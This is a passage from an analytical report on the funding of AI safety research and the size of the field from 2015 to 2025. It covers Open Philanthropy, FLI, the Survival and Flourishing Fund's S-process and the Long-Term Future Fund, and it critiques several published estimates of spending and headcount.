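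The next table does the same for all six large awards, starting each in the year it was made. The $8 million for the Georgetown centre has no stated term, so the table spreads it over 2021–2023, the remaining years of the centre's original grant.

| Year | Six large awards, by date of award | The same awards, spread over their terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $0 | $0 |
| 2016 | $5.6 million | $1.1 million |
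| 2017 | $30.0 million | $11.1 million |
| 2018 | $0 | $11.1 million |
| 2019 | $55.0 million | $22.1 million |
| 2020 | $0 | $12.1 million |
| 2021 | $58.9 million | $29.0 million |

The series is extremely uneven when grants are counted by date of award. It shows zeros in 2018 and 2020, but Open Philanthropy was making smaller grants throughout, so a reader could easily mistake a gap between large grants for a loss of interest. The full record is uneven too. Grilo's results imply that the yearly totals had a standard deviation of about $31 million, which is roughly as large as their average.

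The spread-out series is much steadier and never returns to zero after 2016, though it falls by almost half in 2020, when the OpenAI grant runs out. It is also smaller, because only $87 million of the $149 million in these six awards belongs to the years up to 2021, and the rest was for later use. Counting the awards in full therefore greatly overstates what these recipients had to spend during the supposed trough.

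Spreading a grant evenly over its term only approximates when the recipient spent the money. A new centre has to hire people before it can pay them, so it probably spends less than a fifth of a five-year grant in its first year. A group that grows fast may use up its money early. Only the recipients' accounts would show the actual spending.

Recipients had some security either way. CHAI's first grant covered the five years from August 2016, and Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, renewed it at more than twice the size before it ran out, so CHAI had continuous funding from Open Philanthropy throughout the period. Recipients of smaller, shorter grants had less protection. In 2019, for instance, Open Philanthropy gave the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) $705,000 for its work with CHAI, which included two years of support for the centre but only one for the machine learning researchers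 BERI had hired.

### Grilo's trend line

The line Grilo fitted to the yearly totals rises by $9.34 million a year and accounts for 42% of the variation between years (R² = 0.42). Its p-value is 0.114. Grilo subtracted this from 1 to get about 0.9, and concluded with a "confidence of 90%" that the annual amount had increased.

That step is a common mistake. A p-value is the probability that, if there were no trend, chance alone would produce a slope at least as steep as the observed one, in either direction. It is not the probability that there is a trend given the data, which also depends on how plausible a trend was beforehand.

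The chance that an apparent trend is real depends partly on how many donors have rising budgets. In an invented example, 50 of 100 donors have rising budgets and 50 have flat ones, and seven years of data yield a p-value of 0.114 or less for 40% of the rising budgets. Those 20 donors meet the threshold, as do about 6 of the 50 with flat budgets by chance, so a donor who meets it has a real trend about 78% of the time. If only 10 of the 100 budgets were rising, 4 rising budgets and about 10 flat ones would meet the same threshold, and the figure would drop to 28%.

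Grilo's other regression also shows the problem. He found that the size of individual grants fell slightly over time, with a p-value of 0.539 and an R² of 0.4%. The data provide almost no evidence of a decline, but he used the formula to report 50% confidence that grants had become smaller.

For the yearly totals, the usual 95% confidence interval around the slope runs from about minus $3 million to plus $22 million a year. Seven totals are too few for a precise estimate, and they also break the test's assumption that the years are independent, because a donor who has just made a five-year grant has less reason to give to the same recipient the next year. The slope also depends on when large grants were made. If the Georgetown centre's August 2021 award had come five months later, in January 2022, the slope would have dropped from $9.3 million to a little over $5 million a year, without any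 real change in Open Philanthropy's commitment.

The seven totals are a nearly complete record of what Open Philanthropy awarded under this heading, so it is clear without a significance test that it gave far more in 2021 than in 2016. The test matters for judging whether the rise reflected a steady tendency that would continue, and Grilo's data are weak evidence for that. His prediction for 2025 was about 50% above the forecast on Metaculus at the time.

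### What the records leave out

Which grants count as AI risk funding depends on which of Open Philanthropy's labels are used. In his first analysis, Grilo found that the focus areas on Open Philanthropy's website disagreed with those in its downloadable file, where only three grants had the AI label, and he used the website. A few weeks later, in *Linear regressions of the annual amount granted by Open Philanthropy*, Grilo (2022) used the file's labels to run regressions for every focus area. The slope for AI risk was only $3.07 million a year. The growth appeared under "Longtermism", a broader heading for work on humanity's long-run future, at $8.85 million a year. The R² for AI risk was 0.375, which is exactly the value for seven annual totals when the first six are zero. The file's AI label had probably been applied only to grants from 2021, in which case the lower slope is an artefact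 of the labelling.

Some money for AI risk work is listed under other headings even on the website. The Center for Applied Rationality, a training organization in Berkeley with close ties to MIRI, received about $2.9 million in 2016 and 2018 under effective altruism community growth. How much of that counts as AI risk work is a matter of judgement. *Historical EA funding data*, a compilation of spending by donors in the movement, sorts Open Philanthropy's 25 focus areas into broader causes, and its compiler called the sorting subjective.

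Single grants can be just as hard to classify. Good Ventures filed a $939,263 grant for doctoral students at FHI in February 2020 under global catastrophic risks, AI and biosecurity at once. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists every grant motivated "at least in part" by the organization's hopes for AI governance. The omissions make the total too low, counting mixed grants in full makes it too high, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

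Open Philanthropy sometimes revised grant amounts later. In April 2024, it changed the figure for the second CHAI grant. Longterm Wiki's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers — Scholarship Support* notes that the amount for an AI policy scholarship programme was adjusted for $700 returned in 2020. Most such corrections are trivial, but the total can differ depending on the year the list was downloaded.

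The database does not list applicants Open Philanthropy turned down, which seriously limits its use for studying donor concentration. If every technical grant went to people who shared the funder's view of the problem, the list of grants would look the same whether nobody else had applied or Open Philanthropy had refused the others. The database also omits people who never applied because they expected a refusal.

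The grant records also omit informal help from staff, such as introducing a researcher to an employer, commenting on a plan or encouraging another donor to give. Such help was part of the work Karnofsky described in 2016, when he expected to commit more time than money. Some of it may have mattered more than a small grant.

The database also does not record results, so a grant that produced an important paper has the same five fields as one that produced nothing. Open Philanthropy renewed CHAI's grant at double the size, which suggests it was satisfied, but that is the donor's judgment of its own choice.

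## Grant records of the smaller donors

A researcher whom Open Philanthropy turned down, or who needed only a few thousand dollars, could apply to a handful of smaller funds. The Future of Life Institute, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund made most of these grants. This section leaves out the FTX Future Fund, which opened only in 2022, and the foundations that paid for work on AI's present harms, which had other aims. How much of an alternative to Open Philanthropy the smaller funds offered depends on who funded them and who judged the applications.

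### The Future of Life Institute's grants

*And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) announced that FLI had chosen 37 teams in its first round and planned to award them about $7 million over three years, an average of just under $190,000 per team. The largest grant was probably the $1.5 million for a new centre on AI strategy under Bostrom, mentioned in *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain* (Gaensbauer, 2016). At the low end, the research group AI Impacts got $49,310. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) expected this and a smaller grant from FHI to pay a part-time researcher until September 2016.

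The round mattered because it reached university computer scientists before Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a focus area. In early 2017, most of the money for academic technical research on AI safety still came through FLI.

GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* states that FLI planned to award about $6 million in this round and that Open Philanthropy worked closely with FLI as proposals were submitted and evaluated. Open Philanthropy then added $1,186,000, according to its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017).

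Gaensbauer thought FLI could easily have granted more than twice as much if it had had the money. A commenter replied that Open Philanthropy had topped up the round to cover the grants it thought worth making, and would have given more if it had seen more good proposals. The commenter's account fits the size of the top-up better. But applicants had asked for far more, so the top-up shows only that the money covered the proposals these judges liked.

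The first round used about $5.8 million of Musk's $10 million, which left at most $4.2 million for a second. The 2018 round was therefore probably smaller, unless FLI found another donor. Open Philanthropy helped again, giving FLI $100,000, mainly to organize a new call for technical proposals. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* dates the award to May 2017.

In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave FLI a huge holding of Shiba Inu, a coin that began as a joke. On paper the gift was worth hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than all the other grants in this section combined. That figure is a poor guide to what FLI could raise by selling the coins, because selling so much of a thinly traded coin pushes its price down. The gift also came too late to pay for much work before the end of 2021, so it is best left out of totals for the supposed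 trough.

### The gap feared for 2018

Most of the projects in FLI's first round began by September 2015 and had three years of funding, so many would run out of money at about the same time. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post on the group's website, warned that this could create a "funding cliff" in 2018 for the FLI grantees and for FHI. It still advised donors not to pass up urgent opportunities in order to cover the shortfall, because other funding might turn up.

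The post assumed that the grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% later, partly because universities take months to release a grant. On a total of $7 million, that is about $2.6 million in 2016 and $2.2 million in 2017. The post roughly estimated spending across the field, including company teams, at $6.6 million in 2016 and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. On these figures, FLI's grants would have paid for about two-fifths of the field's work in 2016 and a fifth in 2017.

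Total funding probably did not fall in 2018, because Open Philanthropy's large awards to OpenAI and CHAI were by then worth several times as much per year as the FLI grantees had been spending. But a professor elsewhere whose FLI grant had just ended would have received none of this money, so the total is a poor guide to how the grantees fared.

Later grant lists partly show how AI Impacts and FHI were funded. AI Impacts had to find new money well before 2018, and it was still operating in 2019, when it got $100,000 in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's first round. It got $60,000 in 2020 and $303,000 in early 2021. In addition to its money from Open Philanthropy, FHI got $248,000 for its Research Scholars Programme in late 2020 and $495,000 for its work with BERI a few months later.

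Both groups survived, but they existed to study these risks and had close ties to the donors. It is harder to tell how the university teams fared. Most professors keep their salaries when a grant ends, so the most likely harm is that some of them put their next doctoral student on a different subject. Donors' lists would not show that, and they also overrepresent the groups that survived, because a group that gave up would not appear in them again.

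### The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

In 2019 BERI gave about $2 million of Tallinn's money to start the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). After that, BERI mattered more as a recipient of grants than as a donor. It works alongside university groups and can hire people for them without waiting for the university's administration. In 2021 SFF's donors awarded about $1.4 million for BERI's collaborations with FHI, CHAI, CSER and a Stanford group on existential risk.

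The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects and evaluates applications, and the donors then make most of the grants themselves. The totals below come from its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The other columns combine all the donors' grants to a recipient in the same round.

| Round | Total | Recipients | Median per recipient | Largest recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
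| Late 2019 | $2.01 million | 20 | $75,000 | Longevity Research Institute, $300,000 |
| Early 2020 | $1.82 million | 14 | $110,000 | LessWrong, $430,000 |
| Late 2020 | $3.63 million | 21 | $74,000 | CHAI, $779,000 |
| Early 2021 | $9.76 million | 28 | $199,000 | Center for Applied Rationality, $1,207,000 |
| Late 2021 | $9.61 million | 17 | $500,000 | Long-Term Future Fund, $1,417,000 |

The published lists total $26.8 million, with $2.0 million in 2019, $5.4 million in 2020 and $19.4 million in 2021. Jaan Tallinn gave $23.1 million of this. Another $2.2 million is listed under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's own name, and most of it was money he had given through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, so he supplied more than 90% of the total. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb gave about $1 million and the Casey and Family Foundation gave $500,000.

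These sums overstate what the Survival and Flourishing Fund's donors gave to AI risk work. The fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) also lists research on ageing, emergency food supplies, meditation, environmental law and charter cities. About a third of that round went to groups with no obvious connection to AI.

Donors to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mostly made smaller grants than Open Philanthropy, and some of their choices were unusual. Their average per recipient never reached the roughly $650,000 average of Open Philanthropy's smaller grants. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small group that had worked on AI strategy for years, received a total of $427,000 in four of the five rounds. The Topos Institute, a group of mathematicians, received $895,000 over three rounds. SFF's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021)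 also lists $1 million for David Krueger's research group at Cambridge and $171,000 for a group of British parliamentarians concerned with future generations.

### How the S-process works

SFF chose these grants through its "S-process", short for "simulation process", because it lets donors try out many ways of delegating their decisions. Each round had six "recommenders", who evaluated the applications. It works as follows:

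1. Each recommender enters a marginal value function for every applicant. This is a curve that gives the value of each further dollar to the applicant. It normally slopes down, since a group spends its first dollars on what it needs most.
2. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves.
3. The donors enter similar curves for the recommenders, which state how much they value letting each one direct a further dollar. These curves determine the recommenders' budgets.
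4. The software gives the recommenders turns. On each turn it assigns a small slice of money, $1,000 in 2021, to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most. It takes into account what the applicant has already got from everyone.
5. When the budgets run out, the donors can adjust the results before making the grants.

Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $300,000 each to divide among three applicants. To keep the example short, each slice is $100,000. The invented values are:

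| Recommender and applicant | First $100,000 | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: theory group | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Ana: policy group | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Ana: training camp | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: theory group | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben: policy group | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben: training camp | 9 | 8 | 6 |

If Ana goes first, the software makes these choices:

| Turn | Recommender | Applicant | Value to that recommender |
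|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Theory group | 10 |
| 2 | Ben | Training camp | 9 |
| 3 | Ana | Theory group | 7 |
| 4 | Ben | Training camp | 8 |
| 5 | Ana | Policy group | 6 |
| 6 | Ben | Training camp | 6 |

On the fifth turn Ana's money moves to the policy group, because she values its first $100,000 at 6 and the theory group's third $100,000 at 4. The training camp ends up with $300,000, the theory group with $200,000 and the policy group with $100,000.

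The camp gets half the money even though Ana thinks it is worthless. If the software had averaged the two recommenders' values and funded the six highest, the theory group would have received $300,000 and the camp $200,000. The donors could produce the same result by trusting Ana more and moving $100,000 of Ben's budget to her.

SFF intended this. Its announcements say that the process favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone likes. This helps protect unpopular research, and Open Philanthropy's process had nothing like it. The drawback is that Ana would give the same zero if she thought the camp was harmful.

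In some rounds, a recommender who objected to a grant could keep it off the published list, though the donor could still make it. The recommenders voted unanimously to drop this veto in early 2020, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020), but it returned in the next two rounds. The lists for those rounds and for 2019 may therefore be incomplete. The grants in the fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) add up to $20,000 less than the total the fund gave for that round, though a veto is only one possible reason.

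### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund made the smallest grants of the four. Its reports for 2019 and 2021 include these:

| Report | Total | Grants or grantees | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | $875,150 | 21 | $42,000 |
| August 2019 | $415,697 | 13 | $32,000 |
| May 2021 | $1,650,795 | 27 | $61,000 |
| July 2021 | $982,469 | 18 | $55,000 |

The four reports cover only part of the fund's giving, so they do not add up to yearly totals. They do show that its grants were much smaller than Open Philanthropy's. An average of $32,000 to $61,000 suits one person spending a few months or a year on research or retraining. Open Philanthropy would have needed many more staff to investigate grants of this size individually.

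The Long-Term Future Fund also explained its choices unusually openly. In its *August 2019* report (2019), the manager most in favor of a grant usually wrote the public case for it. This gives outsiders some reasoning to criticize, although a grant's strongest supporter is not the best person to describe its weaknesses.

The Long-Term Future Fund sometimes received a single gift equal to most of what it granted in a round. *April 2019* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019) describes an unexpected donation of about $715,000, equal to 82% of what the fund then granted, which led the managers to reopen applications for two weeks. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) reports $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, equal to 69% of that round's grants. In 2022, about 40% of the fund's income came from Open Philanthropy. The earlier gifts cannot be expressed as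 shares of yearly income, because the fund could carry money over between rounds, but they show that it also relied on a few large donors before 2022.

### How independent the funds were

SFF could have carried on if Open Philanthropy had stopped funding AI risk work, because Tallinn had his own fortune. But it could not have replaced the lost money, since in 2021 Open Philanthropy awarded more than three times as much for AI risk as SFF's donors gave to all causes. The Long-Term Future Fund was more exposed to such a loss because it took money from both. Only donors outside these funds, such as the individuals who gave directly to MIRI, added to the number of separate funding sources.

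The people who judged applications overlapped more than the money did. Daniel Dewey was closely involved in running FLI's 2015 round, and by the time Open Philanthropy reviewed the results in 2017, he was its programme officer for AI risk. FLI's staff also read the review before it was published. Open Philanthropy therefore knew the round very well but could not review it as an outsider.

The clearest overlap is between SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, was a recommender in all five SFF rounds and a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund. He says in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that he built the S-process and worked closely with SFF on it. In those rounds, SFF's donors awarded about $2.4 million to LessWrong and Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind it, and $2.1 million to the Long-Term Future Fund.

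Other recommenders also had ties to recipients. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, was a recommender in the round in which it received $303,000. Andrew Critch co-founded BERI, set up SFF with Tallinn's support, helped develop the S-process and worked at CHAI. He was a recommender in the first two rounds. In early 2021, when he was not among the named recommenders, Tallinn gave $898,000 for his research.

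This overlap is a concern mainly because the same few people's opinions counted several times. A researcher who had failed to convince Habryka, for instance, would have faced him again at the next fund, although other managers and recommenders also had a say. The full extent of the overlap is unknown because 12 of the 30 recommender places in the five rounds went to people who stayed anonymous. None of this shows that anyone steered money to themselves, and in late 2021, at least, recommenders had to declare conflicts of interest and could not fund the groups concerned.

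The links between funds also make it easy to count the same money twice. Tallinn's $675,000 appears in SFF's list as a grant to the Long-Term Future Fund, and again in that fund's reports once it reached individual researchers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists another $1,417,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund and $699,000 for its sister fund for effective altruism projects. About 14% of what SFF's donors gave in 2021 went to funds that would pass it on.

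Tallinn and Moskovitz, the two largest donors, gave through SFF's 2026 round, and many of its recipients got money from both. Tallinn had been the only donor in the 2025 round.

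## Estimates of the field's size and spending

A few people in or near effective altruism have tried to estimate how much was spent on AI risk work in a year, or how many people did it. Adding up the donors' grant lists does not give these figures, because the lists leave out company teams and record awards rather than spending.

Sebastian Farquhar published the earliest series of estimates in a guest post for AI Impacts in February 2017. The main figure for the middle of the period comes from *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to effective altruists. Hilton (2023) combined three methods to estimate head counts in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, and McAleese (2025) updated his 2022 count in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. The newest and least precise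 figure comes from 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*.

The table also includes Toby Ord's range from *The Precipice* and three quick counts of technical researchers. The counts come from 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd, the news site Vox, and a 2021 talk.

| Year | Source | What it counts | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | AI Impacts | Spending by self-identified AI safety projects, including company teams | Budgets, with guesses for companies | $1.75 million |
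| 2015 | AI Impacts | Same | Same | $3.28 million |
| 2016 | AI Impacts | Same | Same | $6.56 million |
| 2017 | AI Impacts | Same | Forecast | $10.5 million |
| 2019 | 80,000 Hours | Money from effective altruist donors | Three-year average of awards, plus a guess for smaller donors | $40 million |
| 2020 | Ord | Spending on reducing AI risk | Expert's range | $10–50 million |
| Up to 2023 | McAleese | Grants from the main effective altruist funds | Awards in the funds' databases | Up about $13 million a year on average |
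| 2017 | Todd | Technical researchers | Recalled in 2022 | 30 |
| 2019 | 80,000 Hours | Highly engaged effective altruists working on AI | Survey share times estimated membership | 430 |
| 2020 | Vox | Full-time technical researchers | Not known | 50 |
| 2021 | Talk | Full-time technical researchers | Not known | Under 100 |
| 2022 | McAleese | Full-time researchers | List of organizations | 300 technical, 100 other |
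| 2022 | Hilton | FTE working directly on existential risk from AI | Average of three estimates | 400 (200–1,000) |
| 2025 | McAleese | FTE at AI safety organizations | List of organizations | 600 technical, 500 other |
| 2026 | 80,000 Hours | People focused on the most important challenges from AI | Not given | A few thousand |

### Farquhar's estimates for 2014–2017

Farquhar tried to count money in the year when people did the work, so his series is the closest thing to a record of spending. He included self-described AI safety projects and others that people in the field pointed out to him. He left out near-term AI policy and computer scientists who worked on verifying or auditing AI systems for other reasons. If an organization also did other things, he counted only a share of its budget. By these rules, the field consisted almost entirely of FHI and MIRI in 2014 and of more than 50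 organizations in 2016.

His figures for companies are guesses. He asked around about how much time researchers spent on safety and multiplied that time by $300,000 a year to cover pay, overheads and computing. For OpenAI in 2016, he assumed one full-time researcher and half of another's time, which comes to $450,000. If there had been three researchers, his total for the year would have been only 7% higher.

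A bigger distortion comes from counting job changes as growth. Farquhar estimated that a researcher who left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much in his model, and several key researchers had made such a move. Companies account for about $1.6 million of his 2016 total, but spending without them still rose from about $2.6 million in 2015 to $5.0 million in 2016.

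The 2017 figure is less reliable. Farquhar called it a very loose guess because it depended on how fast new centres could hire. It also appears to include $1 million for the Center for Applied Rationality. His totals for 2015 and 2016 include almost nothing for that organisation, although it spent $920,000 in 2015. About a quarter of the forecast rise therefore probably comes from a change in what he counted.

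### The jump to $40 million

Read straight down the table, spending grew sixfold between 2016 and 2019. Much of that comes from a change of definition.

80,000 Hours averaged Open Philanthropy's awards for 2017–2019 and made minor adjustments. It guessed that other donors gave $30 million a year to long-term causes and to building the movement, and divided that sum among the causes based on its impressions. It warned that the results were extremely rough and that it had not checked them with the people involved.

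The $40 million figure is still an average of awards, not of spending. The large grants to OpenAI and the Georgetown centre were both awarded in those three years, and they account for $28 million of the yearly average, or about 70%, if 80,000 Hours filed both under AI. Spread evenly over their terms, the two grants come to $21 million for 2019. Using that amount instead of $28 million would by itself lower the total to about $33 million.

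Farquhar's rules would have excluded most of the money in these two grants. He counted only the time of OpenAI's safety researchers, and much of the Georgetown centre's work was on policy questions he would probably have called near-term. Without the two grants, about $12 million a year remains, a little more than twice the $5 million he found outside companies in 2016. But some of the grant money did pay for AI risk work, so spending probably grew between twofold and sixfold from 2016 to 2019.

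Ord's range is wide enough to fit either reading. His book came out during 2020, so the range cannot be based on accounts for the full year. 80,000 Hours later used a figure of about $50 million for 2020, which is the top of Ord's range.

McAleese's funding series covers the years missing from Farquhar's, but it also records awards by date. He subtracted Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund to avoid double counting, but mentions no similar correction for Tallinn's gifts to the same fund. The series also omits money from companies, universities and individual donors, which he estimated at about $45 million in 2023, most of it from companies.

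None of these sources estimates spending in 2021. Spreading Open Philanthropy's six large awards over their terms and adding an average year of its smaller grants gives its recipients about $38 million for that year. That figure is probably too high, because it treats the Georgetown centre as drawing on three grants at once. Tallinn and the other donors to the Survival and Flourishing Fund awarded another $19 million in 2021, though not all of it for AI.

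### Counts of people

The counts for 2019 and 2020 differ widely, at 430 and 50 people, because they cover different groups. The 2020 count, from Vox, includes only full-time technical researchers. For the 2019 count, 80,000 Hours started from about 2,400 highly engaged effective altruists and multiplied by the 18% of their survey answers that named AI as something they were working on, so it includes governance, support staff and people who gave AI only part of their time. A correction of October 2021 also suggests that the 2,400 may describe a larger and less engaged group than "highly engaged" implies.

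In 2022 Todd wrote that there were about ten safety groups of about ten researchers each, up from about 30 people in 2017, which works out to 27% growth a year. These figures are consistent with each other, but he later said that he had produced them off the top of his head and had missed the last year of growth.

Hilton was more systematic, making three estimates of FTE at the end of 2022: one from the AI Watch database, one from McAleese's 2022 count, and one from Gavin Leech's work, which included a share of academic computer science.

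| Basis | Technical | Governance and strategy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 | 151 | 347 |
| Leech | 580 | 100 | 680 |
| McAleese | 267 | 81 | 348 |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 | 419 |

A single high estimate affects the geometric mean (here the cube root of the product of the three numbers) less than it affects an ordinary average, which would have been 458. Hilton rounded the geometric mean to 400. The close match between AI Watch and McAleese is only weak evidence that their figures are accurate, since both relied on lists of known organizations and would miss the same people. Leech's higher figure shows that the estimate depends heavily on whether professors are counted.

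Hilton's number replaced an earlier 80,000 Hours figure of 300. He said the increase of a third reflected a better estimate and not a notable change in the number of researchers. He had spent about two days on the new figure and three or four hours on the old one.

Issa Rice's AI Watch is the only one of these sources with data for every year of the supposed trough. It lists when people started positions at organizations connected with AI safety. New positions rose from 359 in 2015 to 627 in 2016 and 841 in 2018, then more slowly to 931 in 2021. The field can still grow when the number of new positions is level, provided that more people join each year than leave.

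These figures are not head counts. Rice lists 363 people at OpenAI, most of whom did not work on safety, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, appears under ten organizations. Departures are also much harder to find than arrivals. Recorded arrivals minus recorded departures give a net gain of about 3,000 positions between 2016 and 2021, more than seven times Hilton's figure for the whole field. Recorded new positions drop to 534 in 2023, when the field was plainly expanding, so the later entries must be incomplete. The database is still moderate evidence that hiring did not collapse after 2016.

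### Back-casting DeepMind's safety team

McAleese built his 2025 count by searching for organizations, visiting their websites and estimating how many people at each worked on safety. For earlier years, he applied each organization's 2025 number to every year since its founding. This back-casting badly overstates the early headcount of any organization that started small and grew.

Google DeepMind is the clearest case because a figure from the time exists. McAleese gives it 30 technical FTE in 2025 and a founding date of 2010, so his model counts 30 people working on safety there in 2016. Farquhar reported between 3 and 4 at the end of that year, most of whom had only just joined. His figure came from hiring gossip rather than the company, but he could hardly have missed 26 people in a field that small.

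When a reader objected to the early figures, McAleese agreed that they were too high and suggested a straight line from one person at the founding to the present number. For DeepMind, this means adding 29 people over 15 years, or 1.93 a year, which gives about 13 people in 2016 (1 + 6 × 1.93). That is still more than three times what Farquhar reported. Assuming constant percentage growth comes closer to Farquhar's figure. Growing from 1 to 30 people in 15 years takes about 25% a year, which gives 3.9 people in 2016.

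| Year | 2025 figure carried back | Straight line | Constant percentage | Estimate made at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 30 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 2016 | 30 | 13 | 4 | 3–4 |
| 2022 | 30 | 24 | 15 | 20 |
| 2025 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The curve may fit 2016 well only by luck. The figure of one person in 2010 is an assumption, and the curve falls short of the 20 that McAleese estimated in 2022 (range 5 to 60). The 2025 figure is also uncertain, since one reader thought the team had more than 40 people by then.

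The error affects the estimate for the whole field. The organizations that McAleese dates to 2016 or earlier add up to 108 technical FTE. Using Farquhar's figures for DeepMind and OpenAI removes about 40 of them. Another 24 belong to the university groups of Jacob Steinhardt and David Krueger, whose starting dates McAleese called rough guesses in 2022. Steinhardt was still a doctoral student in 2015 and is unlikely to have led nine people a year later. Without those groups, about 44 remain, which is much closer to Todd's estimate of 30 for 2017.

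Back-casting also understates growth because it inflates the figures for the early years but not the last one. McAleese's fitted growth rate of 21% a year for technical FTE is therefore probably too low.

### Growth from 2016 to 2021

The field clearly grew over this period. Every series that covers more than one year rises, even though the series measure different things and have different errors. Spending outside companies rose from about $5 million in 2016 to tens of millions by 2021.

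The number of technical researchers rose from perhaps 30–45 in 2016 or 2017 to between 100 and 240 at the end of 2021. The figure of 100 is close to the limit given in the 2021 talk, and 240 is roughly McAleese's 2022 count without the organizations founded that year. Growth was therefore at least twofold and could have been several times that. A more exact multiple would depend mostly on how technical researchers are defined.

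Technical groups began forming faster around 2020. The founding dates alone show this, so the finding does not depend on back-casting. McAleese lists three technical groups that began in 2017–2019, three in 2020, nine in 2021 and fourteen in 2022 (after removing a duplicate). His list somewhat favours recent groups because it contains no organization that closed before 2024, but the missing groups are unlikely to be numerous enough to explain a difference this large.

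All nine groups founded in 2021, and probably most of those founded in 2022, started before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The field's growth therefore sped up while the public was still paying little attention. Founding dates cannot show whether donors' money, the progress of language models after GPT-3 or something else caused this.

### The field in 2025 and after

McAleese's estimate of roughly 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025 is nearly three times his estimate of 400 for 2022. Technical staff doubled from 300 to 600, which is plausible given how many groups opened. Non-technical staff grew from 100 to 500, and a good part of that increase is probably due to broader counting. For example, McAleese now counts 50 people at the European Union's AI Office, and 15 each at the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which mostly study present harms. He also raised his count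 for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge from 4 to 25, although a researcher there told him that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work.

Other readers thought the total was too low. An academic pointed out that many university researchers work on safety without belonging to an organization that uses the word "safety", and that the list neglected Chinese institutes. Another reader noticed that McAleese kept revising past years upwards and inferred that he might be missing enough people to raise the current figure by 50–100%, which would mean 1,650 to 2,200 FTE if it held for the whole field. This inference is probably too strong, because some of the upward revision came from back-casting rather than newly discovered people.

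The newest figures are higher but vaguer. 80,000 Hours now refers to a few thousand people working on "the most important challenges from AI", a broader category than Farquhar or Hilton counted. Todd told a reader of his newsletter that he was pretty confident the number working on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) was in the thousands, not the tens of thousands. He added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned more recent estimates, which were still unpublished.

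McAleese's list gives a rough idea of how much of the later field grew out of the earlier one. Organizations that existed by the end of 2021 employed about 45% of the people he counted in 2025, or about 35% without OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The donors did not fund all of these organizations, and many of the employees joined after 2021. But the share is large enough that the older groups' survival could have made a real difference to the field's size in 2025.

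## Records of fellowships, workshops and camps

Some of the people in these counts entered the field through training programmes that donors paid for. Between 2016 and 2021, these programmes ranged from a seven-week reading course to a fellowship that could support five years of a doctorate. Several recorded who took part, and a few followed up on what participants did next. It is much harder to work out how many would have done the same without the programme.

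### Doctoral fellowships

In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk on Open Philanthropy's plans, Dewey (2017) explained that building a research field requires professors who can host students, students who want to work on its problems, and workshops where they can meet, and that each is hard to get without the others. Open Philanthropy had so far supported students mainly through grants to their professors. It now planned to pay PhD students directly, because many already had the necessary skills and they had time to explore different approaches. Dewey called the plan experimental.

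He was less confident about AI governance. Technical AI safety could recruit from machine learning, but no academic field had people who understood geopolitics, technology policy and AI. Open Philanthropy was not sure where to find them.

Dewey also explained that he hoped to judge success by tracking the growth of the field, since nobody can rerun history to see which grants improve the long-term future. Growth is measurable, but it is a poor test of a training programme because the field also grows when a programme admits people who were about to join anyway.

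The Open Phil AI Fellowship made its first awards in May 2018. Open Philanthropy's grant list shows five classes, the last in 2022. The figures below come from that list and from the announcements of each class, including Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018 and 2019) and Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022).

| Class | Award | Fellows | Applicants | Award per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
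| 2018 | $1,245,000 | 7 | Over 180 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | $2,325,000 | 8 | Over 175 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | $2,300,000 | 10 | Over 380 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | $1,000,000 | 4 | 397 | $250,000 |
| 2022 | $1,840,000 | 11 | – | $167,000 |

All the award amounts are five-year estimates, since tuition and exchange rates could change. This is probably why Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) gives only $1,135,000 for the first class.

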